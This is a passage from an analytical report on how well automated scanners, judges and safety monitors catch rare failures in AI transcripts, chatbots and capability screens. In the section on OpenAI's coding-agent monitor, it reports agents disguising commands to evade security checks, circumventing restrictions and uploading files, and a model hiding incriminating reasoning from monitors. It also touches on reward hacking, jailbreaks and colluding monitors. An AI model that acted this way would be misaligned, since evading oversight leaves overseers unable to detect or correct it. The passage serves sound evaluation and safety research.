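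A guarantee of sensitivity against the oracle's labels can be even weaker. Suppose the oracle is the judge in the running example, which would flag 2,093 transcripts if it read the whole collection, 95 of them harmful. A cascade that is guaranteed to find 95% of what the judge would flag can still lose 104 of those transcripts, and these could include all 95 harmful ones. This worst case would be very unlikely if the losses were random, but they aren't random when the screen consistently misses one kind of misbehavior.

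Using the oracle's verdicts as reference labels also hides any improvement on the oracle. Anthropic and Google both found cascades that seemed slightly more accurate than their second stage. If the researchers had used the second stage's verdicts as labels, that stage would have scored 100%, and every mistake of its that the screen corrected would have counted as an error.

Accuracy targets can also make a filter stop searching too soon. Kim and colleagues' method first sorts documents into four clusters and has the oracle label a sample from each. If at least 90% of a sample gets the same label, the method applies that label to the whole cluster. With the running example's 100,000 transcripts, the samples would contain about two harmful ones in total, so the method would almost certainly label all four clusters harmless and stop. It would easily exceed its accuracy target but miss nearly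 all of the harmful transcripts.

To get a guarantee about real failures, evaluators would have to set the target for sensitivity and calibrate with expert labels. The calibration items must also represent what the cascade will screen. Kim and colleagues draw a fresh calibration sample because their first-phase labels come disproportionately from clusters that were hard to classify.

To show with 90% confidence that one preset threshold has a sensitivity of at least 90%, evaluators need 22 known cases, and the cascade has to catch all of them. A cascade with a true sensitivity of 95% would catch all 22 only about a third of the time. At a prevalence of 0.1%, experts would have to read about 22,000 randomly chosen transcripts to find 22 cases.

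## Studies that check automated scanners against human graders

The cascades in the previous section were tested on items with known labels. Agent transcripts usually have no labels until people read them, so a scanner's measured accuracy depends on which transcripts the graders read and how many problems they notice.

### How evaluators scan transcripts

Evaluators usually report an agent's pass rate, the share of tasks it completes. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that this figure can hide important details. An agent may pass by reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) or fail because a tool was broken. Mohl and colleagues cite an Institute audit of 6,390 transcripts, which found that one model had refused about 30% of its tasks, submitting the refusal as its answer.

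Evaluators write a rubric that defines the problem they are looking for. A scanner applies the rubric to every transcript and returns a grade with an explanation, and people read the transcripts it flags. Many evaluators use *Inspect Scout*, an open-source program that Meridian Labs developed with the Institute.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a standard procedure with code examples for Inspect Scout. The Institute led the work, and NIST, the US standards agency, contributed to it. NIST describes a process of preparing the logs and then repeatedly revising and validating the scanner. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) advises evaluators to decide first what claim the analysis should support, then check that the logs contain everything needed to judge it. It names missing context as the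 most common obstacle.

### Scanning benchmarks for flaws

Mohl and colleagues broadly followed this guidance. They scanned transcripts from five benchmarks, in which agents fixed software bugs, reproduced published research, wrote code for graphics chips, handled customer service requests and attacked vulnerable websites. Their scanners looked for leaked answers, ambiguous answer formats, guessable answers and broken tools. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each ran every scanner with the same prompts, which the team had finalized before the test.

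The team counted a grade of 2 or 3 as a flag. For each benchmark, they aimed to have people grade 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts:

| Flaw | Transcripts scanned | Transcripts graded by people | Confirmed flaws | Flaws among transcripts that neither model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | 1,081 | 333 | 62 | 9 of 189 |
| Ambiguous answer format | 895 | 163 | 20 | 4 of 109 |
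| Guessable answers | 256 | 79 | 19 | 1 of 48 |
| Broken tools | 895 | 167 | 10 | 1 of 106 |

Only about 3% of the unflagged transcripts had a flaw, but many transcripts were unflagged. Based on the published rates, neither model flagged about 780 of the 1,081 transcripts for leaked answers. If 9 in 189 of those had a leak, the two models together missed about 37 leaks and caught about 110.

The graders saw a larger share of the flagged transcripts, so the team weighted the results to match the whole collection. This made a large difference for ambiguous answer formats. GPT-5.4 flagged 14 of the 20 confirmed flaws, or 70%, but its weighted sensitivity was only 25%, because each flaw it missed represented about seven times as many transcripts as each flaw it caught. The weighted results were:

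| Flaw | Sensitivity of GPT-5.4 | Sensitivity of Sonnet 4.6 | Sensitivity if either flags | Precision if either flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | 70% | 42% | 75% | 37% |
| Ambiguous answer format | 25% | 45% | 61% | 30% |
| Guessable answers | 93% | 44% | 93% | 58% |
| Broken tools | 74% | 17% | 78% | 15% |

Many false alarms occurred because the scanners lacked context. In the research benchmark, agents are supposed to install missing software themselves, but GPT-5.4 often flagged its absence as a broken tool. In the customer service benchmark, it flagged ordinary messages from the customer as leaked answers. Other false alarms occurred because the scanners were stricter than people, often giving a 2 or 3 to ambiguous transcripts that people graded 1.

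Mohl and colleagues also measured agreement across all four grades with a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For ambiguous answer formats, GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.74 even though it caught only a quarter of the flaws. This can happen because weighted kappa penalises small disagreements only lightly, so a scanner that gives a 1 where people give a 2 misses the flaw but lowers its kappa only slightly.

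Clear flaws were rare in the transcripts used to develop the scanners, so the team also planted some. When they gave agents the correct solution, many agents ignored it and did the task honestly, which left little for a scanner to find. When they instructed agents to reveal that they had the solution, the scanners almost always flagged the transcript. The team left planted flaws out of the reported results because sensitivity measured on such obvious cases would be too high.

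### When the graders miss flaws

Mohl and colleagues' graders may have missed some flaws because long transcripts full of code are hard to read. The scanners found some flaws that were difficult or impossible for the graders to identify without help.

The graders could see the scanners' output, which probably made flaws easier to find in flagged transcripts than in unflagged ones. If so, the measured sensitivity is too high. For leaked answers, the two models together had a measured sensitivity of 75%. If graders recognised every leak in the flagged transcripts but only 80% of those in the unflagged ones, the true sensitivity would be about 71%. If they recognised only half of the leaks in the unflagged transcripts, it would be 60%.

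Seeing the scanner's output may also have led graders to accept some false alarms. Hiding the scanner's verdict, as Li and colleagues did in their audit of discarded bug reports, avoids this problem. Evaluators could still show graders the scanner's evidence afterwards and record which grades change.

### How the scanner model changes the result

Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, tested a scanner that checks whether a model's answer follows from the reasoning it wrote beforehand. Evaluators often use this reasoning to explain a model's behaviour, which makes little sense if the answer contradicts it. Santano built a test set of 60 transcripts, editing the reasoning or the answer in about half of them to make the two inconsistent. Three models ran the scanner with the same prompt:

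| Scanner model | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 92% | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 71% |

If 10% of a collection were inconsistent, DeepSeek would find inconsistencies in about 4% of the collection and Opus in about 7%, so switching from DeepSeek to Opus could nearly double the apparent rate. DeepSeek often failed to return its verdict in the required format, which may explain part of its low sensitivity.

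Santano chose Opus because it did best on these 60 transcripts, after many revisions of the prompt, so its 71% is probably somewhat too high. Opus missed all five transcripts in which the reasoning contradicted itself, but with so few examples, its true sensitivity to such contradictions could be as high as 45%.

The scanner flagged between 0% and 26% of real evaluation transcripts, depending on the model and the test. The rate was highest for Gemini 3.1 Pro on multiple-choice questions about how models are trained, mostly because the reasoning seemed too thin to support the answer. But Google provides only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, so the full reasoning may have been adequate. Santano reports no human check of these flags.

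### Detecting omissions in stages

The UK AI Security Institute notes that transcripts can reveal whether an agent leaves out important information. Omissions are hard for a judge to detect because the judge has no text to point to. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in medical notes that AI systems write from recorded consultations.

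One study used 293 notes with one fact deliberately removed and 202 with one fact deliberately added or altered. Eight judges, each using a single prompt, scored these notes and their correct versions. The judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing (50% is chance).

The team then split the task into stages:

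1. A model lists the facts from the consultation without seeing the note.
2. Another model removes doubtful or duplicate facts and grades how important the others are.
3. A judge checks whether each fact is in the note.
4. A fixed rule flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

They also tried a single prompt that told the judge to list the facts and then check each one, and gave the model room to reason:

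| Method | Notes with omissions flagged | Correct notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight single-prompt judges | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Staged pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt that lists and checks facts | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt caught more omissions than the pipeline at about a tenth of the cost per note, so separate stages are not essential. However, the pipeline raised fewer false alarms, and its flags identified the missing fact, so a reviewer can check them quickly.

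The rule for combining the verdicts also affected how many omissions were caught. In a smaller held-out set, flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6% of omissions with a 2.1% false alarm rate. Averaging the same verdicts into a score caught only 7.6% at that false alarm rate, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average.

Fox and colleagues then used a Gemini model instead of a GPT model to check the facts. The pipeline's detection rate on the held-out set rose slightly, from 20.6% to 22.1%, and its false-alarm rate stayed at 2.1%. The change helped a single-prompt judge much more. With GPT, that judge had flagged notes with omissions about as often as correct ones, but with Gemini it caught 16.5% of omissions with a 2.1% false-alarm rate. Staging therefore helped less with Gemini. Some of the improvement may come from reasoning, which the team could turn off for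 GPT but not for Gemini.

The thresholds did not transfer to real notes. On 261 notes from commercial products, the pipeline flagged 52% of those with a confirmed omission and 22% of the others. The single prompt flagged 85% and 44%, respectively. Real notes leave out more facts than the constructed ones, and some apparent false alarms may be omissions that the reference panel missed.

People are also an imperfect reference for omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions, and caught other planted errors at about the same rate.

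### How a denominator can hide misses

The same number of misses can look small or large depending on the denominator. Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, used a language model to filter out flawed facts and questions while building a benchmark for document search. Eight researchers then judged 480 items, half of which the filter had passed and half of which it had rejected. They found 150 flawed items, including 20 that the filter had passed. Cho and Lee describe this as a false negative rate of only 4.2%, but that is one of three possible rates:

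| Denominator | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All items judged | 20 of 480 | 4.2% |
| Items the filter passed | 20 of 240 | 8.3% |
| Flawed items | 20 of 150 | 13.3% |

The 8.3% estimates the share of passed items that are flawed. The 13.3% is the share of flawed items in this sample that the filter missed. The 4.2% measures neither share, and adding more sound items to the sample would lower it without improving the filter. Cho and Lee also report sensitivity of 90% for facts and 84% for questions.

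Those sensitivities apply to a sample split evenly between passed and rejected items. If the filter passes 90% of items in normal use, and the flaw rates in the two groups stay the same, 7.5% of all items would be flawed but passed and 5.4% would be flawed and rejected, so its sensitivity would be only 42%.

### Raising precision by deleting candidates

A later filter can raise a pipeline's precision while discarding harmful transcripts that earlier stages caught. Suppose the screen and judge in the running example pass on 85.5 harmful transcripts and 100 harmless ones, and a third stage removes 40% of the harmful ones and 90% of the harmless ones. Precision rises from 46% to 84%, but the pipeline loses another 34 harmful transcripts. A report that gives only the precision would hide this loss and make the change look like an improvement.

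Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, describes this problem in AI code review, where models propose possible defects and a filter removes the doubtful ones. The reported error rate is:

error rate = wrong claims kept / all claims kept

This formula leaves out real defects that the filter deletes. One version of Kwon's pipeline had no errors in 178 claims but found the planted defect in only 18 of 24 runs. The six misses don't affect the error rate, whether the models never proposed the defect or the filter removed it. An automated scorer, rather than a person, judged the claims.

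Kwon also describes a code-review tool whose filter keeps no list or count of the comments it deletes, so nobody can check them later. Kwon proposes treating a run as incomplete until someone has audited what it dropped.

### What a few confirmed cases can show

Mohl and colleagues aimed for 100 confirmed cases of each flaw but had between 10 and 62. GPT-5.4's estimated sensitivity to broken tools was 74% (95% interval 42% to 100%). It caught nine of the ten confirmed cases, but the estimate is weighted, and a second miss with the same weight as the first would have lowered it to about 59%.

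The effective number of cases can be smaller still if they resemble one another. Kwon compared two versions of the code-review pipeline, which found the planted defect in 22 and 14 of 24 runs. Treating the runs as independent gives a p-value of 0.017. But the 24 runs were three repeats of each of eight cases, and the repeats usually gave the same result. Accounting for this raises the p-value to 0.0625. Several of the leaks in Mohl and colleagues' study also share a cause, such as plotting code that contains the answer, so the 62 confirmed leaks may provide less evidence than 62 unrelated ones would.

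Even so, the two models probably missed at least one leaked answer in eight, assuming the human grades are right. The 95% interval for their combined sensitivity to leaked answers runs from 63% to 88%. GPT-5.4 was also more sensitive than Sonnet 4.6 to guessable answers, with intervals that don't overlap. But these figures apply only to particular flaws and benchmarks, and none of the studies measured sensitivity to rare harmful behaviour in real agent transcripts.

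Measuring what the screen misses in the running example would take much more grading. About one transcript in seven had a leaked answer, and people found 62 leaks by grading 333 transcripts. In the running example, grading 333 of the flagged transcripts would find only about six harmful ones, and none would be a miss, because the screen had flagged them all.

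## Records from deployed systems

Companies that run AI products have large numbers of real conversations, a few of which go badly wrong. The studies in the previous section lacked such data. Some companies have published how many conversations their screens flagged and what people found when they read them. These records can show whether a pipeline works outside a test set. But the companies decide what to measure and publish, and people rarely read the conversations that the screen discarded.

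### An audit of a mental-health chatbot

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, audited Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. They took a random sample of 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for research, and checked whether Ash had offered crisis resources, such as a hotline number, when a user talked about suicide or self-harm. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI.

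Ash has two safeguards. The company trained the chatbot to offer crisis resources, and a separate safety classifier reads the user's messages and displays a banner with resources when it detects a risk. The audit counted a failure when a conversation involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm and neither safeguard offered help.

A language-model judge read each conversation four times. Two psychologists then read the conversations that the judge had flagged and the safety classifier had not, and a third settled their disagreements. There were two batches of 10,000 conversations:

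| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flags needed, out of four readings | 1 | 3 |
| Conversations flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Already caught by the safety classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Read by clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 45 | 35 |
| Failures | 3 | 0 |

All three failures involved self-harm rather than suicide. In one, the user typed the ambiguous abbreviation "SH" at the end of the conversation. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no hotline number. In the third, Ash calmed a user who wanted to self-harm but offered no resources, although the user had received some a week earlier. The team could have argued that some were acceptable, but counted all three as failures.

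Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 flagged conversations. That denominator includes 264 conversations in which the clinicians found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so the chatbot, Ash, had nothing to respond to. Without them, the rate is 3 in 536, or 0.56%. The clinicians did not review the 456 conversations that the classifier caught, and the rate would be higher if some of those were also false alarms. In the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed, Ash was the only safeguard left, and it failed in 3 of them (3.75%).

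### A threshold that clinicians could keep up with

In September, a conversation went to the clinicians if the judge flagged it in at least one of four readings. This produced more false alarms than they could keep reviewing, so in December the team required three flags, using the same judge and prompt. At ten minutes per reading, the two psychologists would have spent about 92 hours on the September batch and 23 on the December one.

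Anyone who compared the two batches without knowing about the change would see a 61% drop in flagged conversations. Most of that drop comes from the change in threshold. Of September's 576 flagged conversations, 318 had only one or two flags, so December's rule would have flagged 258. The drop from 258 to December's 224 is 13%.

In September, none of the 318 conversations with one or two flags was a failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate in that group is below about 0.9%, so the stricter rule would miss at most about three failures per batch. The clinicians had probably spent most of their time on this group. If the safety classifier caught the same share of conversations with three or four flags in both months, about 200 of the 276 conversations that clinicians read in September had only one or two.

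The fall from three failures to none could be due to chance, since three failures placed at random in two equal batches all land in the same batch a quarter of the time. The stricter rule does not explain the fall, because all three September failures had at least three flags.

Raising the threshold was therefore reasonable here, but the team could defend it only because the clinicians had already read the lower group once. A company that sets its threshold by workload from the start has no such data. Its threshold will also rise whenever flags become more frequent, so a real increase in harmful conversations will make the screen less sensitive. A team short of reviewers would do better to keep reading a random sample of the lower group. Reading a quarter of it in December would have added about 50 conversations to the 68 and kept the estimate up to date.

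### What 600 random conversations can show

The figures so far cover only conversations that the judge flagged. To learn about the rest, clinicians also read 600 conversations drawn at random from all 20,000, without knowing how the judge or the classifier had labeled them. They found six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. At the December threshold, the judge had flagged all six, along with five false alarms. Ash had offered resources in each of the six.

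This is the right kind of check, and few companies publish one, but six cases are too few to estimate the judge's sensitivity precisely. The 95% interval runs from 54% to 100%. A judge that misses a quarter of cases would still catch all six 18% of the time.

The sample contained no failures, which gives an upper bound of 3/600, or 0.5%, on the failure rate. That is 100 failures in 20,000 conversations. If there were 30, the sample would contain none of them 40% of the time. The audit shows at least three failures and probably no more than 100.

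Stamatis and colleagues note that the 0.5% bound and the 0.38% rate among flagged conversations are of the same order of magnitude. The two figures are shares of different totals, so their similarity does not mean that they confirm each other. The 0.38% corresponds to three conversations and the 0.5% to 100.

They also give a much lower estimate of 3 to 5.5 failures. They get the upper figure by dividing the three known failures by 54%, the lowest plausible value for the judge's sensitivity. This assumes that the judge detects failures as often as other cases of risk. Ash had recognised the risk in all six cases used to measure that sensitivity, so none of them was a failure. When the chatbot doesn't recognise a risk, the user has often expressed it indirectly, and the judge may well miss it for the same reason. If the judge caught only one failure in ten, the three known failures would imply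 about 30 in total, which the random sample does not rule out.

The judge's prompt is another reason for caution. It states that the detection system did not flag the conversation. This was false for 456 of the 800 conversations the judge flagged, and it could make the judge more inclined to pass a conversation. The prompt also warns that false alarms are "deeply harmful" to users. That warning suits a system that interrupts conversations, but in an audit a false alarm only takes up some of a clinician's time. Finally, the prompt instructs the judge not to flag users who are resisting an urge to self-harm and have ways of coping, so a failure in such a conversation might never reach a clinician.

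Six cases in the random sample of 600 imply about 200 in the whole collection. Clinicians had confirmed 80 cases that the safety classifier missed, so it missed about two in five. This estimate is rough because the true total could be anywhere from about 75 to 430, but even at 430 the classifier would have missed nearly a fifth. The chatbot's own response is therefore an important safeguard. In one conversation, a user set up a code of shapes and colours for different levels of risk. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier wasn't triggered, but the chatbot interpreted the message correctly and offered resources.

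Tightening the bound would take far more reading. To show with 95% confidence that the 20,000 conversations contain fewer than ten failures, clinicians would have to read about 5,200 of them, chosen at random, and find no failures. That would take over 860 hours. Even then, the result would cover only users who share their data, and it would show only whether Ash offered resources, since Stamatis and colleagues point out that mentioning a hotline is not the same as responding well.

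### An ordering agent whose quality gate flagged nothing

Unlike the mental-health audit, the pipeline described in *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) did not get the judge's flags to the people who needed to see them. The product is an agent that takes food and drink orders for brands in South-East Asia. It is in commercial use, but the conversations in the study came from a program that generated test customers for a Singapore coffee brand. Each test customer sent five to nine messages. The program favoured difficult situations, such as cancellations and complicated diets, so defects were probably more common than with real customers.

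An automated gate passed or failed each conversation. It flagged none in a batch of 100, but an analyst who read the full records confirmed 23 distinct defects. Across the study, reviewers found that the agent sometimes placed an order without a clear confirmation, ignored an explicit confirmation, or lost track of what was in the customer's cart.

The gate caught none of the 23 defects, so Zhang and colleagues put a 95% upper limit of about 14% on its sensitivity. The program's code shows that the gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule that the program checked after each message. Its sensitivity to every other defect was therefore zero by design, whatever the sample. A language-model judge also scored each conversation on whether the agent understood the customer, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its service. The judge could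 write a note about a suspected bug, but the gate did not use the scores or the notes.

The judge's notes contained information that the gate's results left out. In 125 of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug. Based on their keywords, 114 of these notes described problems with confirmations or the cart. The rubric had no category for such problems, so the judge marked down 113 of those 114 conversations for brand voice. The gate passed all 220 conversations. In an earlier set of 381, it failed 121, all because the agent had not responded. It passed all 144 in which the agent responded and the judge wrote a note.

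The rubric also missed other kinds of defect. Reviewers confirmed 30 recurring kinds over the whole project, and the rubric covered none of the 15 that concerned cart contents, confirmations, recovery from interruptions, or safety. In one safety test, the customer mentioned a dairy allergy and then asked the agent to confirm the order anyway. To grade the agent's response, the judge would have to check whether the cart already contained dairy, which scoring brand voice doesn't require.

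The title's figure of one in five seems to describe the rubric rather than the gate. It comes from a batch of 31 conversations in which the system captured two of nine recurring defects. Those 31 are among the 100 that the gate passed, so the two captures must have come from the separate log of low scores.

#### Would connecting the judge to the gate be enough?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detected the defects, but the system then discarded its observations. They recommend adding the missing categories to the rubric and letting the system fail a conversation because of low scores or notes. The claim that the judge often detected the defects needs more evidence, because they don't report how many of the 125 notes were correct.

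Another part of the study suggests that many of the judge's notes were wrong. Two annotators independently read 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 and the other in nine, with eight in common. Together they found defects in 16 of the 80, or 20%. The judge wrote notes on 57% of the conversations in its set. If defects were equally common in both sets, and the annotators together missed few, at most about a third of the notes could be right. A gate that acted on every note would fail more than half of all conversations, mostly by mistake. It would be safer to treat the notes as a first screen and have a person or a stricter judge check them.

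The annotators' overlap also gives a way to estimate how many defects both of them missed. Ecologists use the same method to count animals, by marking those they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch:

estimated total = number found by A × number found by B / number found by both

Here that gives 15 × 9 / 8, or about 17 conversations with defects, one more than the annotators found between them. By this estimate, the first annotator caught 89% of the defects and the second 53%. The method assumes that the annotators miss defects independently. If some defects are hard for anyone to see, both annotators will miss them, and the true total will be higher.

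A single analyst confirmed the 23 defects in the batch of 100, and another reader might have found more. The finding about the gate does not depend on the exact number, because the gate did not use the judge's verdict in any conversation. The study covers one product and one rubric, so it can't show how common such disconnected gates are. A company can find out whether it has one by planting a few obvious defects and checking whether the final output changes. The rates measured for individual stages would not reveal the fault, because a judge can score well on its own test set even if no later stage uses its verdicts.

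### OpenAI's two-tier biology monitor

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) gives separate rates for two stages that work together. ChatGPT Agent can browse the web and run programs for a user. A fast classifier checks whether content in a conversation concerns biology and passes any that does to a language model, which OpenAI calls the reasoning monitor. The monitor decides whether the agent's response would help someone make a biological weapon or do other dangerous work. The system checks all of the agent's traffic, including user messages, tool results and final answers.

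| | Topic classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What it looks for | Any content about biology | Dangerous biological assistance |
| Test data | Resembles ordinary traffic | Deliberately difficult examples |
| Source of the labels | Synthetic | Biology experts |
| Recall (sensitivity) | 0.960 | 0.838 |
| Precision | 0.737 | 0.647 |

Multiplying the recall of two stages gives a cascade's overall recall only when both figures describe the same cases. These two don't, so their product, 0.80, doesn't show that the system catches 80% of dangerous content.

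The topic classifier's 0.960 is the share of all biology content that it passes on. Dangerous content is a small part of that, and the 4% that the classifier misses could include any amount of it. The worst case is:

lowest possible sensitivity to dangerous content = 1 − (1 − recall for biology content) / share of biology content that is dangerous

If half of the biology content were dangerous, the classifier would have to catch at least 92% of the dangerous items. If a tenth were dangerous, the minimum would fall to 60%. At 4% or below, the minimum is zero, because the missed content could include every dangerous item. Most biology questions come from students, patients and researchers, so the dangerous share of ordinary traffic is almost certainly far below 4%, in which case the 0.960 figure sets no minimum above zero. The classifier probably catches more than 96% of openly dangerous requests,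 since their subject is obvious, but it may catch far fewer if a user disguises the subject.

The reasoning monitor's 0.838 is probably too low, because OpenAI filled the test set with borderline examples and with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. A monitor should do better on plainer examples. However, the multiplication rule requires the monitor's sensitivity among cases that the topic classifier passes on, and OpenAI did not first run the test items through that classifier to select them.

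The labels also differ. Experts labeled the monitor's test set, but the classifier's recall measures agreement with synthetic labels. OpenAI also chose the classifier's threshold to give a recall of at least 0.95, so the 0.960 partly reflects that choice.

The true sensitivity could therefore be well above or well below 0.80. If the classifier sends 99% of openly dangerous content to the monitor, and the monitor catches 95% of that, the system catches 94%. If attackers disguise the subject so that the classifier sends only half to the monitor, and the monitor catches 84% of that half, the system catches 42%. To measure the true sensitivity, OpenAI would have to run both stages on one set of dangerous responses labeled by experts and count those that either stage missed.

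Even that would be a rate for single items. OpenAI expects that anyone building a weapon would need the model's help for weeks or months, and a single flag could trigger a review of the person's account. Repeated requests therefore give the system several chances to catch the person, unless one jailbreak gets past it every time, so OpenAI has concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests.

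#### Figures in later system cards

OpenAI used the same two monitors for GPT-5, released the following month. It reprinted the earlier figures in GPT-5's system card and explained that it had not repeated the tests because the monitors had not changed. But the monitors were now checking a different model's answers, and the users were different too, since developers could now build GPT-5 into their own products. Either change can alter a monitor's sensitivity, so the reprinted figures are not evidence about how well the monitors worked on GPT-5.

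The card also contains evidence from a public red-teaming platform, where testers tried 28,367 times to get help with biological weapons from GPT-5 and submitted 277 high-quality reports of success. OpenAI sorted these reports into six kinds of jailbreak and reviewed ten examples of each. Its monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and OpenAI judged the other two not really harmful.

Blocking all 58 examples would normally show a sensitivity of at least 95%. But examples of the same jailbreak tend to succeed or fail together, so the evidence may be closer to six independent tests than to 58. A monitor that stops only 61% of all kinds of jailbreak would have a 5% chance of stopping all six. Experts looking for weaknesses also found ways past the monitors. The UK AI Security Institute, which had details of the monitors that ordinary users don't see, found one jailbreak that evaded every layer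 of protection, and OpenAI was fixing that vulnerability when it published the card.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers a model for biological research, gives no recall figure for a monitor. The model answers advanced biology questions that OpenAI's public models would refuse, and no automated monitor blocks its answers as it writes them. Instead, OpenAI investigates organisations before giving them access and looks for signs of misuse afterwards. The first screen is now the decision to approve a customer, and its errors are harder to measure because OpenAI can learn that it approved an unsuitable customer only if the later checks reveal the misuse.

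### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

OpenAI also monitors the coding agents its employees use for actions against the wishes of the people they work for. In March 2026 it reported that the system covered 99.9% of this internal traffic. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's most capable model. It read everything the agent had seen and done, including the agent's written reasoning. People reviewed the more serious flags within 30 minutes.

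The monitor detected agents disguising commands so that other security checks would not recognise them, calling other copies of a model to get around restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI said it had found no sabotage, scheming (secretly pursuing goals of its own) or deliberate underperformance. It also reported that the monitor had flagged everything employees had independently reported, along with other cases.

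That comparison is a useful minimum test, because a monitor that missed what employees noticed in passing would clearly be inadequate. But it doesn't measure the monitor's sensitivity to behaviour that employees overlook. Suppose agents misbehave 100 times, 40 times blatantly and 60 times subtly. Employees report ten of the blatant cases. The monitor flags all 40 blatant cases and a third of the subtle ones:

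| | Reported by employees | Overlooked by employees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the monitor | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Missed by the monitor | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

In this example the monitor flags everything that employees reported and 50 more cases, yet its sensitivity is only 60%. The 40 cases that both the employees and the monitor missed do not appear in the company's records. The overlap method used for the ordering agent gives an estimate of 60 × 10 / 10, or 60 cases in total, which implies that the monitor missed nothing. The method fails here because the same cases are easy for both employees and the monitor to notice.

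A small number of reports would limit the comparison even if employees noticed a random selection of cases. If they had reported ten cases, a monitor with 74% sensitivity would flag all ten about 5% of the time.

The coverage figure is similarly limited, because the monitor can still miss misbehaviour in the 99.9% of traffic it reads. The remaining 0.1% comes mainly from unusual or local set-ups that OpenAI had not yet connected to the monitor, and agents might behave differently there.

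The monitor's sensitivity matters most for the finding of no sabotage or scheming. OpenAI would need to know the sensitivity to turn that finding into an upper bound with the corrected rule of three, but nobody can estimate it from past cases because there are no confirmed ones. An agent that schemes would also try to avoid detection, unlike one that takes a forbidden shortcut to finish a task.

The monitor and the agents may also be the same model or close relatives, and may share blind spots. In the worst case, a scheming monitor could withhold reports about a scheming agent. A researcher who works on the system has acknowledged this risk and said that several monitors, including older models, read each session. This helps only if the older models make different mistakes from the newer ones.

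People may also disagree about what counts as a case. After an apparently automated process asked one agent for the time hundreds of times, the agent began replying with instructions to delete security keys. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion, while some outside readers thought the agent was trying to make the questions stop. Including or excluding such an episode changes the measured sensitivity, especially when there are few cases.

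To measure what the monitor misses, OpenAI would need cases that neither the monitor nor the employees had selected. People could read a random sample of unflagged sessions, but as in the mental-health audit, the sample would have to be large, and serious misbehaviour by coding agents is probably rarer than talk of suicide on a mental-health service. Testers can produce cases faster by instructing an agent to misbehave without being noticed and counting how often the monitor catches it. The researcher described such tests as a high priority. Their result depends on how well the testers imitate an agent that hides misbehaviour without being told to, and planted cases are often easier to spot than real ones.

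OpenAI later extended this kind of monitoring to all customer use of GPT-6 Astra in which the model operates tools, and said that this required significant computation. It also found that Astra was harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to put incriminating information there. It remained undetected in some tests that pushed it to evade the monitors. A monitor that relies on that reasoning is therefore likely to have lower sensitivity for Astra than for earlier agents, so catching everything that employees reported about those agents is weak evidence that it will catch Astra.

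## Capability tests that decide whether costly trials are run

Developers also screen whole models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, such as being able to help a beginner make a biological weapon. They start with automated tests, and may go on to studies by experts or trials with human participants, which can take months. A developer rarely learns for certain which of its models had such an ability, so it can't measure its screen's sensitivity or precision by counting errors, as evaluators of transcripts can.

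### How OpenAI stages its tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves. Each area has two danger levels. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create known threats. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process without human intervention. The assessment works as follows:

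1. Every model within the framework's scope takes a set of automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a danger level.
2. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders.
3. The group decides that the model has reached the level, decides that it hasn't, or asks for a "deep dive". This can include expert red-teaming, tests by outside organisations and laboratory studies.
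4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. OpenAI's board of directors can reverse it.

A model that crosses an indicative threshold doesn't automatically go on to a deep dive, because the group may find the automated results convincing enough. If OpenAI classifies a model as High in biology, it must have safeguards against misuse in place before release. If it classifies a model as Critical, it must also have safeguards during development, and it has committed to halting development until it has specified those safeguards.

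If a model scores below the indicative thresholds, the group can recommend no further action. A dangerous model that does badly in the first stage may then never reach the second, as with an early stop in Simon's two-stage design. OpenAI plans periodic deep dives to check its automated tests, but the framework doesn't require them for a random sample of low-scoring models. If OpenAI ran them only on high-scoring models, it would find false alarms but no misses.

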